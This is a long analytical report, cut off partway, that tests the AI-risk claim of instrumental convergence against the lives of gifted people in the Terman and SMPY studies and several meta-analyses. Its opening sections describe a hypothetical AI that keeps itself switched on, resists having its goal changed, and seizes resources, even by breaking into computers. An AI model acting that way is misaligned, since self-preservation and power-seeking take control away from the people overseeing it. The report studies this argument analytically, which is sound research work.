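# Does Greater Intelligence Bring Greater Ambition? Evidence from the Lives of Exceptionally Gifted People

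## What is the claim, and how could human lives test it?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources, influence and survival. It is one of the main reasons people give for expecting trouble from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If it holds, a very capable system would tend to gather power whatever its designers intended. Critics often answer with human examples. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that the smartest people do not dominate everyone else.

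Both positions rest on an assumption about how intelligence and ambition are related in people, and psychologists have collected evidence on that relationship for a century. In 1921 Lewis Terman of Stanford University began testing Californian schoolchildren so that he could follow the highest scorers through life. The Terman study eventually included 1,528 of them. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 people who reasoned exceptionally well as children. Together the two studies provide a long record of what very intelligent people wanted, what they did and how content they were with the result, though neither was designed to answer questions about machines.

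### Any goal, similar means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument about machines first. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's standing example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the first step of the argument. A robot that is turned off can't play chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. It doesn't need survival as a separate goal, because the reason to stay on follows from the goal of playing chess.

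By the same reasoning, the robot would seek resources. In the longer version that Omohundro gave in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it needs computing power to run its search and could use money for chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into other computers or robbing a bank to get these resources. The robot would also have reason to resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because that would take time from chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath with an obsession. He also defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. The argument depends heavily on that definition, which excludes an agent that pursues its goal half-heartedly or only by customary methods.

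In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, separated the argument into two theses. The first, which he named the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, an enormously intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi for ever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to become stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

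The second is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that some things make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. The pi calculator, for example, doesn't value matter or energy for their own sake, but with more of both it could build more computers and calculate more digits.

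The two theses are compatible because orthogonality is about final goals, which can be anything at all, and convergence is about the means to them, which tend to overlap. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a recent book on AI risk, gives the example of drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all stop for fuel. Convergence would be unsurprising if orthogonality were false, because agents that all shared one final goal would naturally share the means to it.

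The theses differ greatly in how well human lives can test them. Orthogonality concerns what is possible, and one brilliant recluse and one brilliant tyrant are enough to illustrate it. It doesn't predict how often intelligence and a love of power occur together, so a correlation of any size between them would be consistent with it. Bostrom also regards all human minds as a small, tight cluster within the space of possible minds. If he is right, even a combination that never occurred in people might occur in other kinds of minds.

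Human lives can test the convergence thesis more directly, because Bostrom adds that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which means would serve its ends. If money and influence serve most human ends, we would expect more intelligent people to pursue them more. This report uses "coupling" for the degree to which higher intelligence comes with a stronger desire for resources, rank or influence. Strictly, the thesis predicts more pursuit, which need not involve a stronger desire. It also predicts this only where the extra power raises the chance of success enough that the increase, multiplied by the value of success to the agent, exceeds what the agent gives up to get that power. A seat in a legislature, for example, would take up most of a poet's working week and add almost nothing to the chance of writing a good poem. Bostrom himself notes that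 agents without an easy way to acquire resources or put them to use may often find that acquiring more is not worthwhile.

The word "intelligence" also means different things in Bostrom's argument and in the studies of gifted children. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The studies measured general mental ability, which is what different kinds of intelligence tests measure in common and what psychologists ordinarily mean by "intelligence". The two surely overlap, but a child can be superb at analogies and algebra and grow into an adult who plans his own life badly. For that adult, the inference from "more intelligent" to "more likely to see the use of power" is weaker than the argument needs.

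### Wanting power, using it and getting it

People who ask whether the intelligent seek power often conflate three questions: whether intelligent people want power more than others do, whether they use it more as a means to something else, and whether they get it more often when they try.

Evidence about what people want comes from parents' and teachers' ratings of the children in Terman's study, personality tests, and questionnaires asking SMPY members what mattered to them in life. Reports of satisfaction are also relevant, since a person who is content with a modest position at fifty presumably has no great unmet desire for a higher one.

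Using power is harder to observe. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which most adults in modern societies file because failing to do so would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want, though no one would say that humans have a drive to file them. People can seek influence for the same kind of reason. A biologist who loathes committees may still join the one that allots laboratory space. Finding out whether gifted people behave this way requires looking at their careers and biographies, and at what they did when the work they cared about came to need money, staff or permission. SMPY's occupational records help, as do the lives of the most extreme cases. This question is the closest to instrumental convergence but has the least data, because surveys record whether people won a promotion and seldom why they wanted it.

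Getting power depends on ability, luck and other people's willingness to follow. Studies of politicians, executives and the very rich are relevant, but a count of who holds power cannot by itself separate the desire for power from success in getting it. The share of a group that holds power is the share that tries for it multiplied by the success rate of those who try. If gifted people were half as likely as others to try and twice as likely to succeed, they would hold power at the same rate as others. Someone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that intelligence affected neither ambition nor success.

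Humans also want resources for reasons that a chess robot would not share. Bostrom observes that people accumulate far more than their bodies need, largely for social ends such as status, mates, friends and influence. So a gifted person who accumulates money may want it for the same social reasons as other people, with no particular project in mind. Wealth alone does not distinguish that person from the biologist on the committee.

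### Ambition and its neighbours

"Ambition" needs similar care, because in everyday speech it refers to several motives, and a person can have one without the others. The organisational psychologists Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller (2012) treat ambition as a persistent and general striving for success, such as rank and wealth. It is persistent because it continues after the first promotion, and general because it isn't limited to one task or field. They distinguish it from the achievement motive, which is the wish to do a task well, whatever the rewards. The power motive, the wish to control or influence other people, is also different from ambition.

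Achievement motive, ambition and power motive can vary separately. A chemist might spend eleven years on one molecule, repeat measurements that had already satisfied her referees, twice refuse to head the department, and forget to ask for a rise. Her achievement motive is extremely high, but her ambition and power motive are low. If she later moves to a field with more prizes and begins to care about a chair, her salary and an academy fellowship, but still leaves her students to themselves, her ambition has risen while her power motive is unchanged. A director who likes deciding what forty other chemists will work on, but doesn't care about title or pay, has a high power motive and low ambition.

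People who love the work, the rank or the control might all get the same score on an intelligence test and all work sixty hours a week. This makes the research difficult, because motives are much harder to record than hours. *Intellectual Precocity*, a 2021 review by Lubinski and Benbow, two psychologists who have long worked on SMPY, reports that gifted adults differ widely in how many hours they would work even in an ideal job. This is good evidence that they differ in how committed they are to a career, but it doesn't show which of these motives drives a person at the top of the range.

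### How researchers find gifted people

In 1921 and 1922, Terman searched for gifted children mainly in the schools of California's larger and medium-sized urban areas. As Terman and Oden recount in *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (1947), each teacher in grades three to eight named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest child in it, and the brightest child from the previous year's class. These children took a group intelligence test. The promising ones then took a short form of the Stanford-Binet, which an examiner gives to one child at a time, and the best of those took the full version.

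The threshold for entry was an IQ of 140. On the Stanford-Binet of the day, IQ was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average fourteen-year-old scored 140. Terman and Oden call the threshold "purely arbitrary". It was meant to keep the sample within the top 1 percent, and they attached no theory of genius to it. About sixty children got in with scores between 135 and 139, mostly siblings of members or older pupils for whom the test had too few hard questions. Most high-school members qualified through a group test instead, also by scoring in the top 1 percent.

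To check the method, the staff tested every pupil in three schools after the teachers had made their nominations. The procedure was catching close to 90 percent of the children who could have qualified. Terman and Oden add that the missing children may have been less outstanding in their schoolwork or less vocal in class. Children whom teachers overlook are quite likely less driven, so a sample without them will look a little more driven than gifted children really are. However, the most fruitful single nomination was that of the youngest child in the class, which required no judgement from the teacher.

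Family background is a larger worry. About 31 percent of the fathers in the main group were professionals and another 50 percent were in business or semiprofessional work, while fewer than 7 percent did semiskilled or unskilled labour. Children of Italian, Portuguese, Mexican and Black families made up a smaller share of the group than of the surrounding cities, and the staff did not visit the schools that only Chinese and Japanese children attended. If Terman's group turns out more successful or more ambitious than the Californian average, some of the difference is probably due to their homes, since children can also learn ambition from their families.

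SMPY solved a problem with Terman's tests, which were too easy to distinguish among the most able children. A child who answers nearly everything correctly might have been able to answer much harder questions, so a school test gives much the same score to a child who is one in a hundred and a child who is one in ten thousand. SMPY therefore gave children no older than thirteen the SAT, which American universities use to assess applicants aged seventeen and eighteen. Lubinski and Benbow report that, in those years, a score of 500 out of 800 in mathematics or 430 in the verbal part marked the top 1 in 200, and 700 or 630 marked the top 1 in 10,000. The people above the higher cutoff are the profoundly gifted. If the same children had taken the SAT at seventeen, almost all would have scored near the maximum, and the test could not have separated the two groups.

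A single high score was enough to classify a child as profoundly gifted, so some who reached the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics were only near the top 1 percent in verbal reasoning. SMPY also found the children through talent searches, and when a twelve-year-old takes a college entrance test, an adult has generally arranged it. SMPY's members, like Terman's, may therefore come from families that push their children more than most do.

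The finer measurement matters because, as Lubinski and Benbow point out, the top 1 percent covers over a third of the whole range of ability. IQ scores within it run from about 137 to beyond 200, though few people score near the upper end. The arguments about AI concern minds well above the ordinary, and differences within this band are the closest human comparison.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence on coupling consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in personality research but leaves many exceptions. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, about 60 of every 100 people in the upper half on one trait will be in the upper half on the other, compared with 50 by chance. A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Intelligence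 might increase ambition, ambition might lead a child to practise the skills that intelligence tests measure, or an educated home might raise both.

In a gifted sample there is the further complication of range restriction. When everyone in a sample scores within a narrow band, differences in score have little room to go along with differences in anything else, and the correlation shrinks although the underlying relation has not changed. The size of the effect depends on the spread of scores, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population and *u* is the sample's standard deviation divided by the population's, the correlation in the sample will be about

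*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

provided that the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it. Terman and Oden report a standard deviation of 10.6 points among the members who took the Stanford-Binet, against something like 16 in children generally. A population correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and ambition would appear among those members as about 0.20. In the group of 428 high-school pupils the standard deviation was only 4.8, partly because their test ran out of hard questions, and there the same correlation would come down to about 0.09. With 428 people that is barely distinguishable from zero.

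Finding no link between intelligence and ambition within a gifted sample is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated in the general population. It is better evidence about whether people at the very top differ in ambition from people who are merely far above average. That narrower question should probably matter more to anyone reasoning from human lives to minds beyond the human range, and SMPY is well suited to it because its participants' scores vary widely.

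Counts of achievements also need to be compared with base rates, meaning the share of people in general who have some feature. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans earn a doctorate, so the 44 percent that Lubinski and Benbow report for SMPY's profoundly gifted members is remarkable. For rarer distinctions, the samples are too small. Suppose that one person in a million reaches some very high office, and that gifted children are a hundred times as likely as others to do so. We would then expect a sample the size of Terman's to contain an average of 0.15 office-holders, so finding none would be almost no evidence against such an advantage.

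Terman's most famous embarrassment is of this kind. His staff screened William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and rejected both because their scores were too low. Both later won Nobel Prizes in physics, and commentators have used the story against the study since the early 1990s. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) argue in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists* that the study was likely to miss future laureates because they are so rare and its IQ cutoff was so high.

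The observation that most powerful people are not especially brilliant is also weak evidence against a link between intelligence and power, because brilliant people are rare. If being in the top 1 percent for intelligence made a person ten times as likely to gain power, that group would still supply only about 9 percent of the powerful, and a casual observer would see no connection.

All studies of this sort have some weaknesses, however good their statistics. Most of what psychologists know about gifted people's motives comes from those people's own accounts. "I want to make a contribution" looks better on a form than "I want to be in charge", and highly intelligent respondents may be unusually good at noticing this, which would make the coupling between intelligence and ambition seem weaker than it is. Dropout could also distort findings about success and contentment, since participants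 whose careers have gone badly have less reason to keep returning questionnaires.

Period and country also matter. Terman's subjects averaged about thirty-five in 1945, so many looked for their first jobs during the Depression and spent their early thirties in a country at war. Both studies are American, and what an ambitious person can hope to gain, or admit to wanting without disapproval, varies a good deal between societies.

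The limit is most severe for women. Of the 1,528 members of Terman's study, 671 were girls, and they grew up when custom and many employers' rules kept women out of most positions of rank. Their careers reflect what was open to them at least as much as what they wanted. If a woman of that generation held no office at fifty, her job title doesn't show whether she had no desire for power or wanted it but had no chance to use it.

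## Does ambition rise with intelligence?

More intelligent people tend to want success, rank and wealth only slightly more than others do, if at all. The most direct evidence comes from Terman's participants. *On the Value of Aiming High* (Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller, 2012) analyzed the records of 717 of them. Because the records span about seven decades, the study could examine both where ambition came from and what it led to.

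### Ambition among Terman's participants

Participants and their parents both rated the participants' ambition. The combined ratings are more trustworthy than either set alone because the two groups make different mistakes. Participants know their own hopes but may understate or exaggerate them, while parents see mostly behaviour and may be biased by pride or disappointment.

Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller then estimated how strongly various personal and family characteristics predicted these ratings. They reported path coefficients, each of which is the estimated rise in ambition, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The coefficient was .31 for conscientiousness (self-discipline and organisation), .27 for extraversion (energy, sociability and responsiveness to rewards), .26 for the prestige of the parents' occupations, and .09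 for general mental ability.

These figures are not quite comparable, because one standard deviation of ability was only 10.58 IQ points in this group, compared with 16 in the general population. A participant's IQ would have to be about 31 points higher to predict as much extra ambition as one standard deviation of parental prestige does, and few pairs of participants were that far apart. Using the 16-point standard deviation gives a fairer comparison and raises the coefficient for ability from .09 to about .14, which is still only about half the size of the others.

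A path coefficient can also miss indirect effects. If intelligence made children more outgoing, and being outgoing made them ambitious, the whole effect would appear in the model as an effect of extraversion. But the raw correlations, which hold nothing constant, are just as small. Ability correlated .02 with the participants' own ratings of their ambition and .09 with their parents' ratings.

Poor ratings of ambition are unlikely to explain this result, because the ratings were related to other measures. Participants rated as more ambitious went on to get more education, enter more prestigious occupations and, decades later, earn more. The ratings also had a coefficient of .31 with conscientiousness.

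A more serious limit is that the ratings measured purpose and drive, and had little to do with control over other people. A participant determined to prove one theorem and another determined to govern California could both have earned the highest rating. The study therefore provides good evidence about striving in general, weaker evidence about the desire for rank and wealth, and almost no evidence about the power motive.

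### What a stronger link would have looked like

Range restriction must have shrunk the correlation between ability and ambition in Terman's group, but could it have hidden a strong one?

With standard deviations of 10.58 and 16, the ratio *u* is about 0.66. The formula for the shrinkage can be turned round to estimate the population correlation *r* from the observed correlation *r′*:

*r* = *r′* / √(*u*² + *r′*²(1 − *u*²)).

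The correction raises the correlation from .02 to about .03 for the participants' own ratings and from .09 to about .14 for the parents' ratings. It multiplies small correlations by roughly one and a half, so those near zero stay near zero.

As we saw, a true correlation of .30 in the population would shrink to about .20 in this group. Measurement error would reduce it further, because neither an IQ test nor a rating of ambition is perfectly reliable. If we assume reliabilities of .9 for the test and .8 for the combined ratings (where 1 means no error), we would expect to observe a correlation of about .17.

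The observed correlation is about .07. This is slightly more than the average of .02 and .09 because some of the errors in the two ratings cancel out when we combine them. I assume that the two ratings correlate about .3 with each other, but other plausible values make little difference. With 717 people, the standard error is about .04, so chance would often move the result by that much in either direction. The expected value of .17 is more than two and a half standard errors above the observed correlation.

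A true correlation of .30 is therefore hard to reconcile with the data. True correlations of 0, .10 and .20 would produce observed correlations of about 0, .06 and .11 in this group on average, and the observed .07 is compatible with all three. Correcting it for measurement error and range restriction gives a best estimate of about .12 for the population, with a plausible range from roughly 0 to .25. At .12, differences in intelligence would account for about 1.5 percent of the variation in ambition.

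This estimate could be too low because the correction assumes that Terman's staff selected children on ability alone, when in fact teachers made the first nominations. A teacher would probably name a brilliant child even if he was lazy, while a child near the threshold might need some eagerness to get noticed. The lower scorers in the group would then be unusually driven, which would lower the correlation between ability and ambition. This bias was probably modest, since the search missed few of the children who could have qualified.

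The correction also assumes that ambition rises in a straight line with ability. If it rose steeply up to an IQ of 120 and then levelled off, Terman's group would show almost no link even though the general population showed a clear one. Only studies that include ordinary people can rule this out.

### Does the general population show more?

Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Of Anchors & Sails*, report meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, for 3,543 pairings of a personality trait with a mental ability. They corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement but not for range restriction.

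They define ambition as a tendency towards initiative, competitiveness and a strong will in pursuit of goals, which is close to Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's definition but with more weight on competition. An appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023), gives the correlation between ambition and general mental ability as .06, from 78 samples totalling 46,473 people. For achievement, the trait closest to the achievement motive, the correlation is .04 across 132 samples. If the link were strong among ordinary people and disappeared only among the gifted, these figures should have been much larger.

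The missing correction for range restriction makes little difference here. Even if the typical sample had only four-fifths of the normal spread in ability, the .06 for ambition would rise to less than .08.

Other traits have higher correlations, and the results depend heavily on the ability and samples studied. The table shows the corrected correlations from Stanek and Ones. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason about new problems without relying much on prior knowledge.

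| Trait | General mental ability, all samples | General mental ability, without Project Talent | Fluid ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | .04 | .04 | −.02 |
| Ambition | .06 | .06 | −.04 |
| Dominance | .11 | .10 | .06 |
| Activity | .23 | .09 | −.06 |
| Industriousness | .32 | .13 | .03 |
| Achievement via independence | .37 | .37 | .32 |

The .32 correlation for industriousness, which suggests that intelligent people are more driven, comes mostly from a single study. Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960, supplied about 92 percent of the people in that calculation. A second appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), reports a correlation of .13 for the other 88 samples. By the benchmark that Stanek and Ones use, .10 is small, .20 medium and .30 large.

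Project Talent might still be the better guide, because its sample was representative, while other studies often recruit from a narrower range of ability. But range restriction can't account for a gap this large. Before any correction for reliability, the average correlation in the other samples was .10, and the published averages imply that Project Talent's was about .28. Range restriction could shrink .28 to .10 only if the other samples had about a third of the normal spread in ability, and even Terman's group had two-thirds. A difference in spread should also have affected the correlation for dominance, but that correlation barely changes when Project Talent is left out.

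More likely, the industriousness questions in Project Talent measured something a little different from those in other studies. Stanek and Ones describe industriousness as being hard-working, resourceful and competent. A bright student who says she is competent may just be reporting her marks, so I would not use .32 as a general estimate of how much harder intelligent people want to work.

*Of Anchors & Sails* is more positive, concluding that interest in ideas, activity, industriousness and emotional stability all go with higher ability. The link with interest in ideas holds up very well. But the correlation for activity (being energetic and busy) falls from .23 to .09 without Project Talent, so that link is much less secure.

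#### Ability to reason, or things learned?

The last column of the table is important because tests of general mental ability usually include vocabulary, arithmetic and other things people have to learn, and a determined child will learn more of them. If drive improves test scores in this way, it should correlate more with knowledge than with fluid reasoning.

This is roughly what happens. Ambition correlates −.04 with fluid ability across 57 samples, while its average correlation with measures of acquired knowledge is .14. Industriousness has a correlation of only .03 with fluid ability, though from just nine samples, and correlations above .23 with most kinds of knowledge. Stanek and Ones themselves suggest that industriousness directs people's abilities into learning, which takes sustained effort over years. (The knowledge figures for industriousness include Project Talent, so their size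 is less reliable than their direction.)

The same result appears, with more data, for induction, the ability to find the rule behind a pattern. Industriousness correlates .13 with induction when Project Talent is included, but Stanek and Ones found a correlation of −.04 in the remaining 72 samples, which contain about 90,000 people.

Part of the small positive link between intelligence and drive probably exists because drive raises test scores. An ambitious person may study hard, for example, and score well on a vocabulary test as a result. This part of the link isn't evidence that greater intelligence brings greater ambition.

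Achievement via independence is the exception in the table. It correlates at .37 with general mental ability and .32 with fluid ability, although the second figure comes from only 629 people. The trait is a drive to reach goals, particularly where nobody sets the structure. Since plain achievement has a correlation near zero, independence probably accounts for most of the correlation. Intelligent people seem to prefer to pursue their aims in their own way, which is different from wanting a higher position.

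#### The wish to be in charge

Dominance, a facet of extraversion, is the closest of these traits to the power motive. Its correlation with general mental ability is small (.11) but unusually stable, and excluding Project Talent lowers it only to .10. The correlation is .06 for fluid ability and .03 for induction, the latter based on 201 samples with nearly 600,000 people.

With a correlation of .11, between 53 and 54 of every 100 people in the upper half on ability would also be in the upper half on dominance, compared with 50 by chance. The difference would be larger at the extremes. If the relation continued in a straight line, people three standard deviations above average in ability, at an IQ of about 148, would on average be a third of a standard deviation above average in dominance. The typical person at that level would be more dominant than about 63 percent of the population and,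 with the correlation of .06 for ambition, more ambitious than about 57 percent.

That tendency is real, and someone who believes in coupling could fairly cite it, but it is far too weak to predict what any individual wants. Dominance is also partly a habit of behaviour. People who often know the answer may get used to leading a group without especially wanting to.

The desire to think accompanies high intelligence more reliably than any other desire in these data, and its relation to intelligence is much stronger than that of ambition. General mental ability correlates .40 with the trait that Stanek and Ones call ideas, an interest in abstract questions, and .28 with need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thought.

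People with higher ability are also more likely to have an internal locus of control, the belief that what happens to them depends on what they do. The correlation is .23 (.24 for fluid ability). This fits Bostrom's argument better than the results for ambition do, because his argument is about recognizing which means would achieve a goal. Someone who thinks that effort makes no difference has little reason to seek influence for any purpose. But a person can believe they could get a promotion without wanting one.

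The correlations behind these averages also vary widely. For ambition, Stanek and Ones estimate that 80 percent of the true correlations in different settings lie between −.16 and .29. More intelligent people may well be noticeably more ambitious in some schools or companies and noticeably less ambitious in others. This may be because ambition depends on what a particular place rewards, but the pooled figures can't show that.

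Another large meta-analysis, by Anglim and colleagues (2022), had similar results. According to *Of Anchors & Sails*, it found negligible to small relations between conscientiousness and ability, and small negative relations between acquired knowledge and two facets of extraversion, sociability and sensation seeking. Conscientiousness and extraversion were the two personality traits that best predicted ambition in Terman's group. If intelligence barely raises either trait, it has no obvious way to increase ambition through personality. However, the two meta-analyses probably share many of the same original studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

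### Are clever people more ruthless?

Omohundro compares his chess robot to a sociopath, which suggests testing more specifically whether intelligent people are more willing to deceive and exploit others to get what they want.

Psychologists study this mainly through the Dark Triad, three unpleasant but fairly common traits. Machiavellianism is a readiness to ignore social norms and use deceit for personal gain. Narcissism combines self-importance with a wish for admiration. Psychopathy involves boldness, meanness, weak self-restraint and little empathy. Someone who seeks power at other people's expense would probably score high on at least one of these traits, though none of them is the same as the power motive.

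*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) examined two plausible but opposing hypotheses about intelligence and manipulation. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that manipulation is difficult, so people who are good at thinking should do more of it. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantage. Across 48 independent samples, the review found no consistent relation between general mental ability and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, and concluded that neither hypothesis had enough support.

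In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, Michels (2022) started from a similar idea, that high ability should help people carry out complex manipulation, and used a much larger set of 143 studies. According to a summary by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research and tools, the correlations ranged from −.05 to .03 in the earlier meta-analysis and from −.06 to .08 in the later one, with wide differences between individual studies.

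*The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026), a synthesis of existing meta-analyses, lists correlations with cognitive ability of .03 for Machiavellianism, .01 for narcissism and −.06 for psychopathy. It adds little independent evidence because it reuses published meta-analyses, but it confirms that the average correlation is close to zero.

In the data of Stanek and Ones, people with higher fluid ability were slightly *less* manipulative. Non-manipulativeness had a correlation of .09 with fluid ability, based on 53 samples with more than 70,000 people. In the same table, however, Machiavellianism has a correlation of .20 with fluid ability, though only .01 with general mental ability. This could mean that people who are good at abstract reasoning are more calculating, but the .20 deserves less trust because it comes from only three samples with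 1,070 people.

Self-reports are especially weak evidence here, because clever manipulators have good reason to give answers that make them seem harmless. Researchers would need ratings by colleagues or records of what people did to settle the question.

### Did drive make the difference to success?

Intelligence predicts ambition poorly, but ambition might explain what gifted people do with their intelligence. Terman's group included both eminent scientists and men in ordinary jobs, and his staff wanted to know why their careers differed.

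In the first comparison, which Terman and Oden reported, three judges independently read the records of 730 men who were at least twenty-five in 1940. They rated each man on how far he had used his superior intellectual ability, and gave little weight to income. The researchers then compared the 150 highest-rated men with the 150 lowest-rated.

In *The Fulfillment of Promise* (1968), Melita Oden repeated the comparison on men in middle age, using the 100 most successful and the 100 least successful. Success again meant work that called on a man's intellectual gifts. The successful group contained professors, scientists, doctors and lawyers. The other group had many technicians and tradesmen, along with some professionals whose careers had gone badly. The two groups barely differed in average childhood IQ, but they differed much more in confidence, persistence and early encouragement from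 their parents.

Range restriction also weakens this result as evidence that intelligence stops mattering above a certain level, a claim it is often cited to support. If the top and bottom 150 of 730 men differed by only five IQ points, the correlation between IQ and success would be about .17 in a group with Terman's narrow spread of scores, which corresponds to about .25 in the general population. A seemingly trivial IQ difference between two gifted groups can therefore be compatible with a respectable effect of intelligence.

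The comparison is more informative about drive. In 1940 each man rated himself on about a dozen traits, and his wife and a parent rated him too where possible. In all three sets of ratings, the same four traits most separated the successful men from the others: persistence in accomplishing ends, integration towards goals as opposed to drifting, self-confidence, and freedom from feelings of inferiority.

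But by 1940 everyone knew how the men's careers were going. A wife whose husband has just become a professor will find it easy to remember how persistent he was, and a man who has lost two jobs may decide that he has always drifted. Success can also create drive. People who get promoted have reason to try for the next promotion, while repeated failure would discourage almost anyone. From the 1940 ratings alone, we couldn't tell whether the drive came before the success.

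Parents and teachers had rated the same men as children in 1922, some eighteen years before the judges sorted them into groups, so the men's later careers could not have influenced these ratings. The boys who later succeeded had received higher ratings, especially for prudence, self-confidence, perseverance and the desire to excel.

Their schooling fits this order of events. In elementary school the two groups earned about the same marks. They began to separate early in high school, and 90 percent of the successful men eventually graduated from college, compared with 37 percent of the unsuccessful men. A gifted child may do well at ten on ability alone because the work is easy, but later work demands more effort, so a lack of drive would begin to show.

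This makes it likely that drive contributed to success, but family background could have produced both. Half of the successful men had fathers who were college graduates, compared with 15 percent of the unsuccessful men. Such a father could pay for college, introduce his son to useful people, show him what a professional career looked like, and teach him to want one. Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's coefficient of .26 for parents' occupational prestige suggests that children do pick up ambition at home, or inherit some of it. Family background may also have affected the early ratings, since a teacher in 1922 might easily have seen more perseverance in a lawyer's son than in a labourer's.

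Another problem is that the judges counted a man who could have been a physicist but preferred carpentry as a failure, however skilled and hardworking he was. The comparison therefore shows that persistent boys from educated homes were more likely to enter intellectual careers. It is much weaker evidence about whether they wanted power, since a professor with no interest in running anything could be among the most successful men in the study.

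## What do people in the top 1 in 10,000 want, and what careers do they choose?

People in the top 1 in 10,000 reach prominent positions more often than people merely in the top 1 in 100, but almost all of the difference comes from university professorships. The men among them work slightly shorter hours. Both men and women name their families much more often than their careers when asked what makes life worth living.

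Terman's tests could not separate these levels of ability. The evidence comes from SMPY, which questioned its members when they were about fifty.

### Four groups at fifty

SMPY gave the same questionnaire to four groups. It had selected three of them in childhood, by test scores alone. Replies came from 1,159 people in the top 1 percent, 491 in the top 0.5 percent and 334 in the top 0.01 percent (the profoundly gifted). The fourth group was 525 people who in 1992 had recently begun doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics at leading American programmes, and SMPY deliberately recruited about as many women as men. The top 1 percent and top 0.5 percent groups, which date from the 1970s, answered in 2012 and early 2013, and the other two answered in 2017 and 2018. Around 70 percent of those approached took part.

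These are still SMPY's latest published figures on careers. Lubinski's publication list (2026) has one newer SMPY report, from 2025, on members' education. Benbow and Lubinski (2026) announced in *Study Updates* another survey of the two 1970s groups for January 2027, when most members will be in their sixties.

Comparing the three groups chosen in childhood directly tests whether ambition rises with intelligence. Before they turned fourteen, the profoundly gifted men had averaged 715 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, while the men in the other two groups had averaged 539 and 567. If greater intelligence strengthened the desire for rank, wealth or control, the careers and priorities of the profoundly gifted should differ from those of the other groups.

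The test has some weaknesses. The profoundly gifted members are about eight years younger than the top 1 percent group, so they started work in a different economy, with more careers open to women. SMPY chose the 1970s groups for mathematical ability, while a profoundly gifted child could also qualify through verbal reasoning. The groups probably overlap a little, since a few children in the top 1 percent group would have met the highest cutoff.

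### Which positions become more common?

SMPY's researchers counted five kinds of position as "high-impact": tenured professorships at research-intensive universities, legal posts at major firms or agencies, top executive posts at Fortune 500 companies (the largest American companies by revenue), posts as heads of major hospital divisions, and senior government posts. Experts had judged the other four comparable in standing to the professorships. The table gives the percentage of each group in each kind of post, followed by the approximate number of people, calculated from the percentages.

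| Group | Professors | Lawyers | Fortune 500 executives | Hospital leaders | Senior government | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, 707 men | 4.7 (33) | 2.5 (18) | 0.6 (4) | 2.1 (15) | 3.0 (21) | 12.9 (91) |
| Top 1%, 452 women | 1.3 (6) | 1.5 (7) | 0.4 (2) | 2.2 (10) | 2.0 (9) | 7.4 (34) |
| Top 0.5%, 330 men | 6.4 (21) | 3.0 (10) | 1.2 (4) | 2.4 (8) | 2.1 (7) | 15.1 (50) |
| Top 0.5%, 161 women | 2.5 (4) | 2.5 (4) | 0.6 (1) | 3.7 (6) | 3.1 (5) | 12.4 (20) |
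| Top 0.01%, 263 men | 10.3 (27) | 3.8 (10) | 3.0 (8) | 1.9 (5) | 0.8 (2) | 19.8 (52) |
| Top 0.01%, 71 women | 12.7 (9) | 1.4 (1) | 0.0 (0) | 2.8 (2) | 2.8 (2) | 19.7 (14) |
| Doctoral students, 270 men | 15.9 (43) | 1.1 (3) | 1.1 (3) | 0.0 (0) | 1.5 (4) | 19.6 (53) |
| Doctoral students, 255 women | 11.4 (29) | 0.4 (1) | 4.3 (11) | 0.0 (0) | 2.0 (5) | 18.1 (46) |

The totals rise steadily with ability across the three groups chosen in childhood, which could reasonably be cited as evidence for coupling. But professorships account for most of the difference between the profoundly gifted and the top 1 percent, making up 5.6 of the 6.9 percentage points among men and 11.4 of the 12.3 among women. A tenured professor has high standing and considerable freedom, but often controls little beyond a few students and a grant. This fits Stanek and Ones's finding that intelligence is much more closely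 related to a drive to pursue one's own aims independently than to ambition in general.

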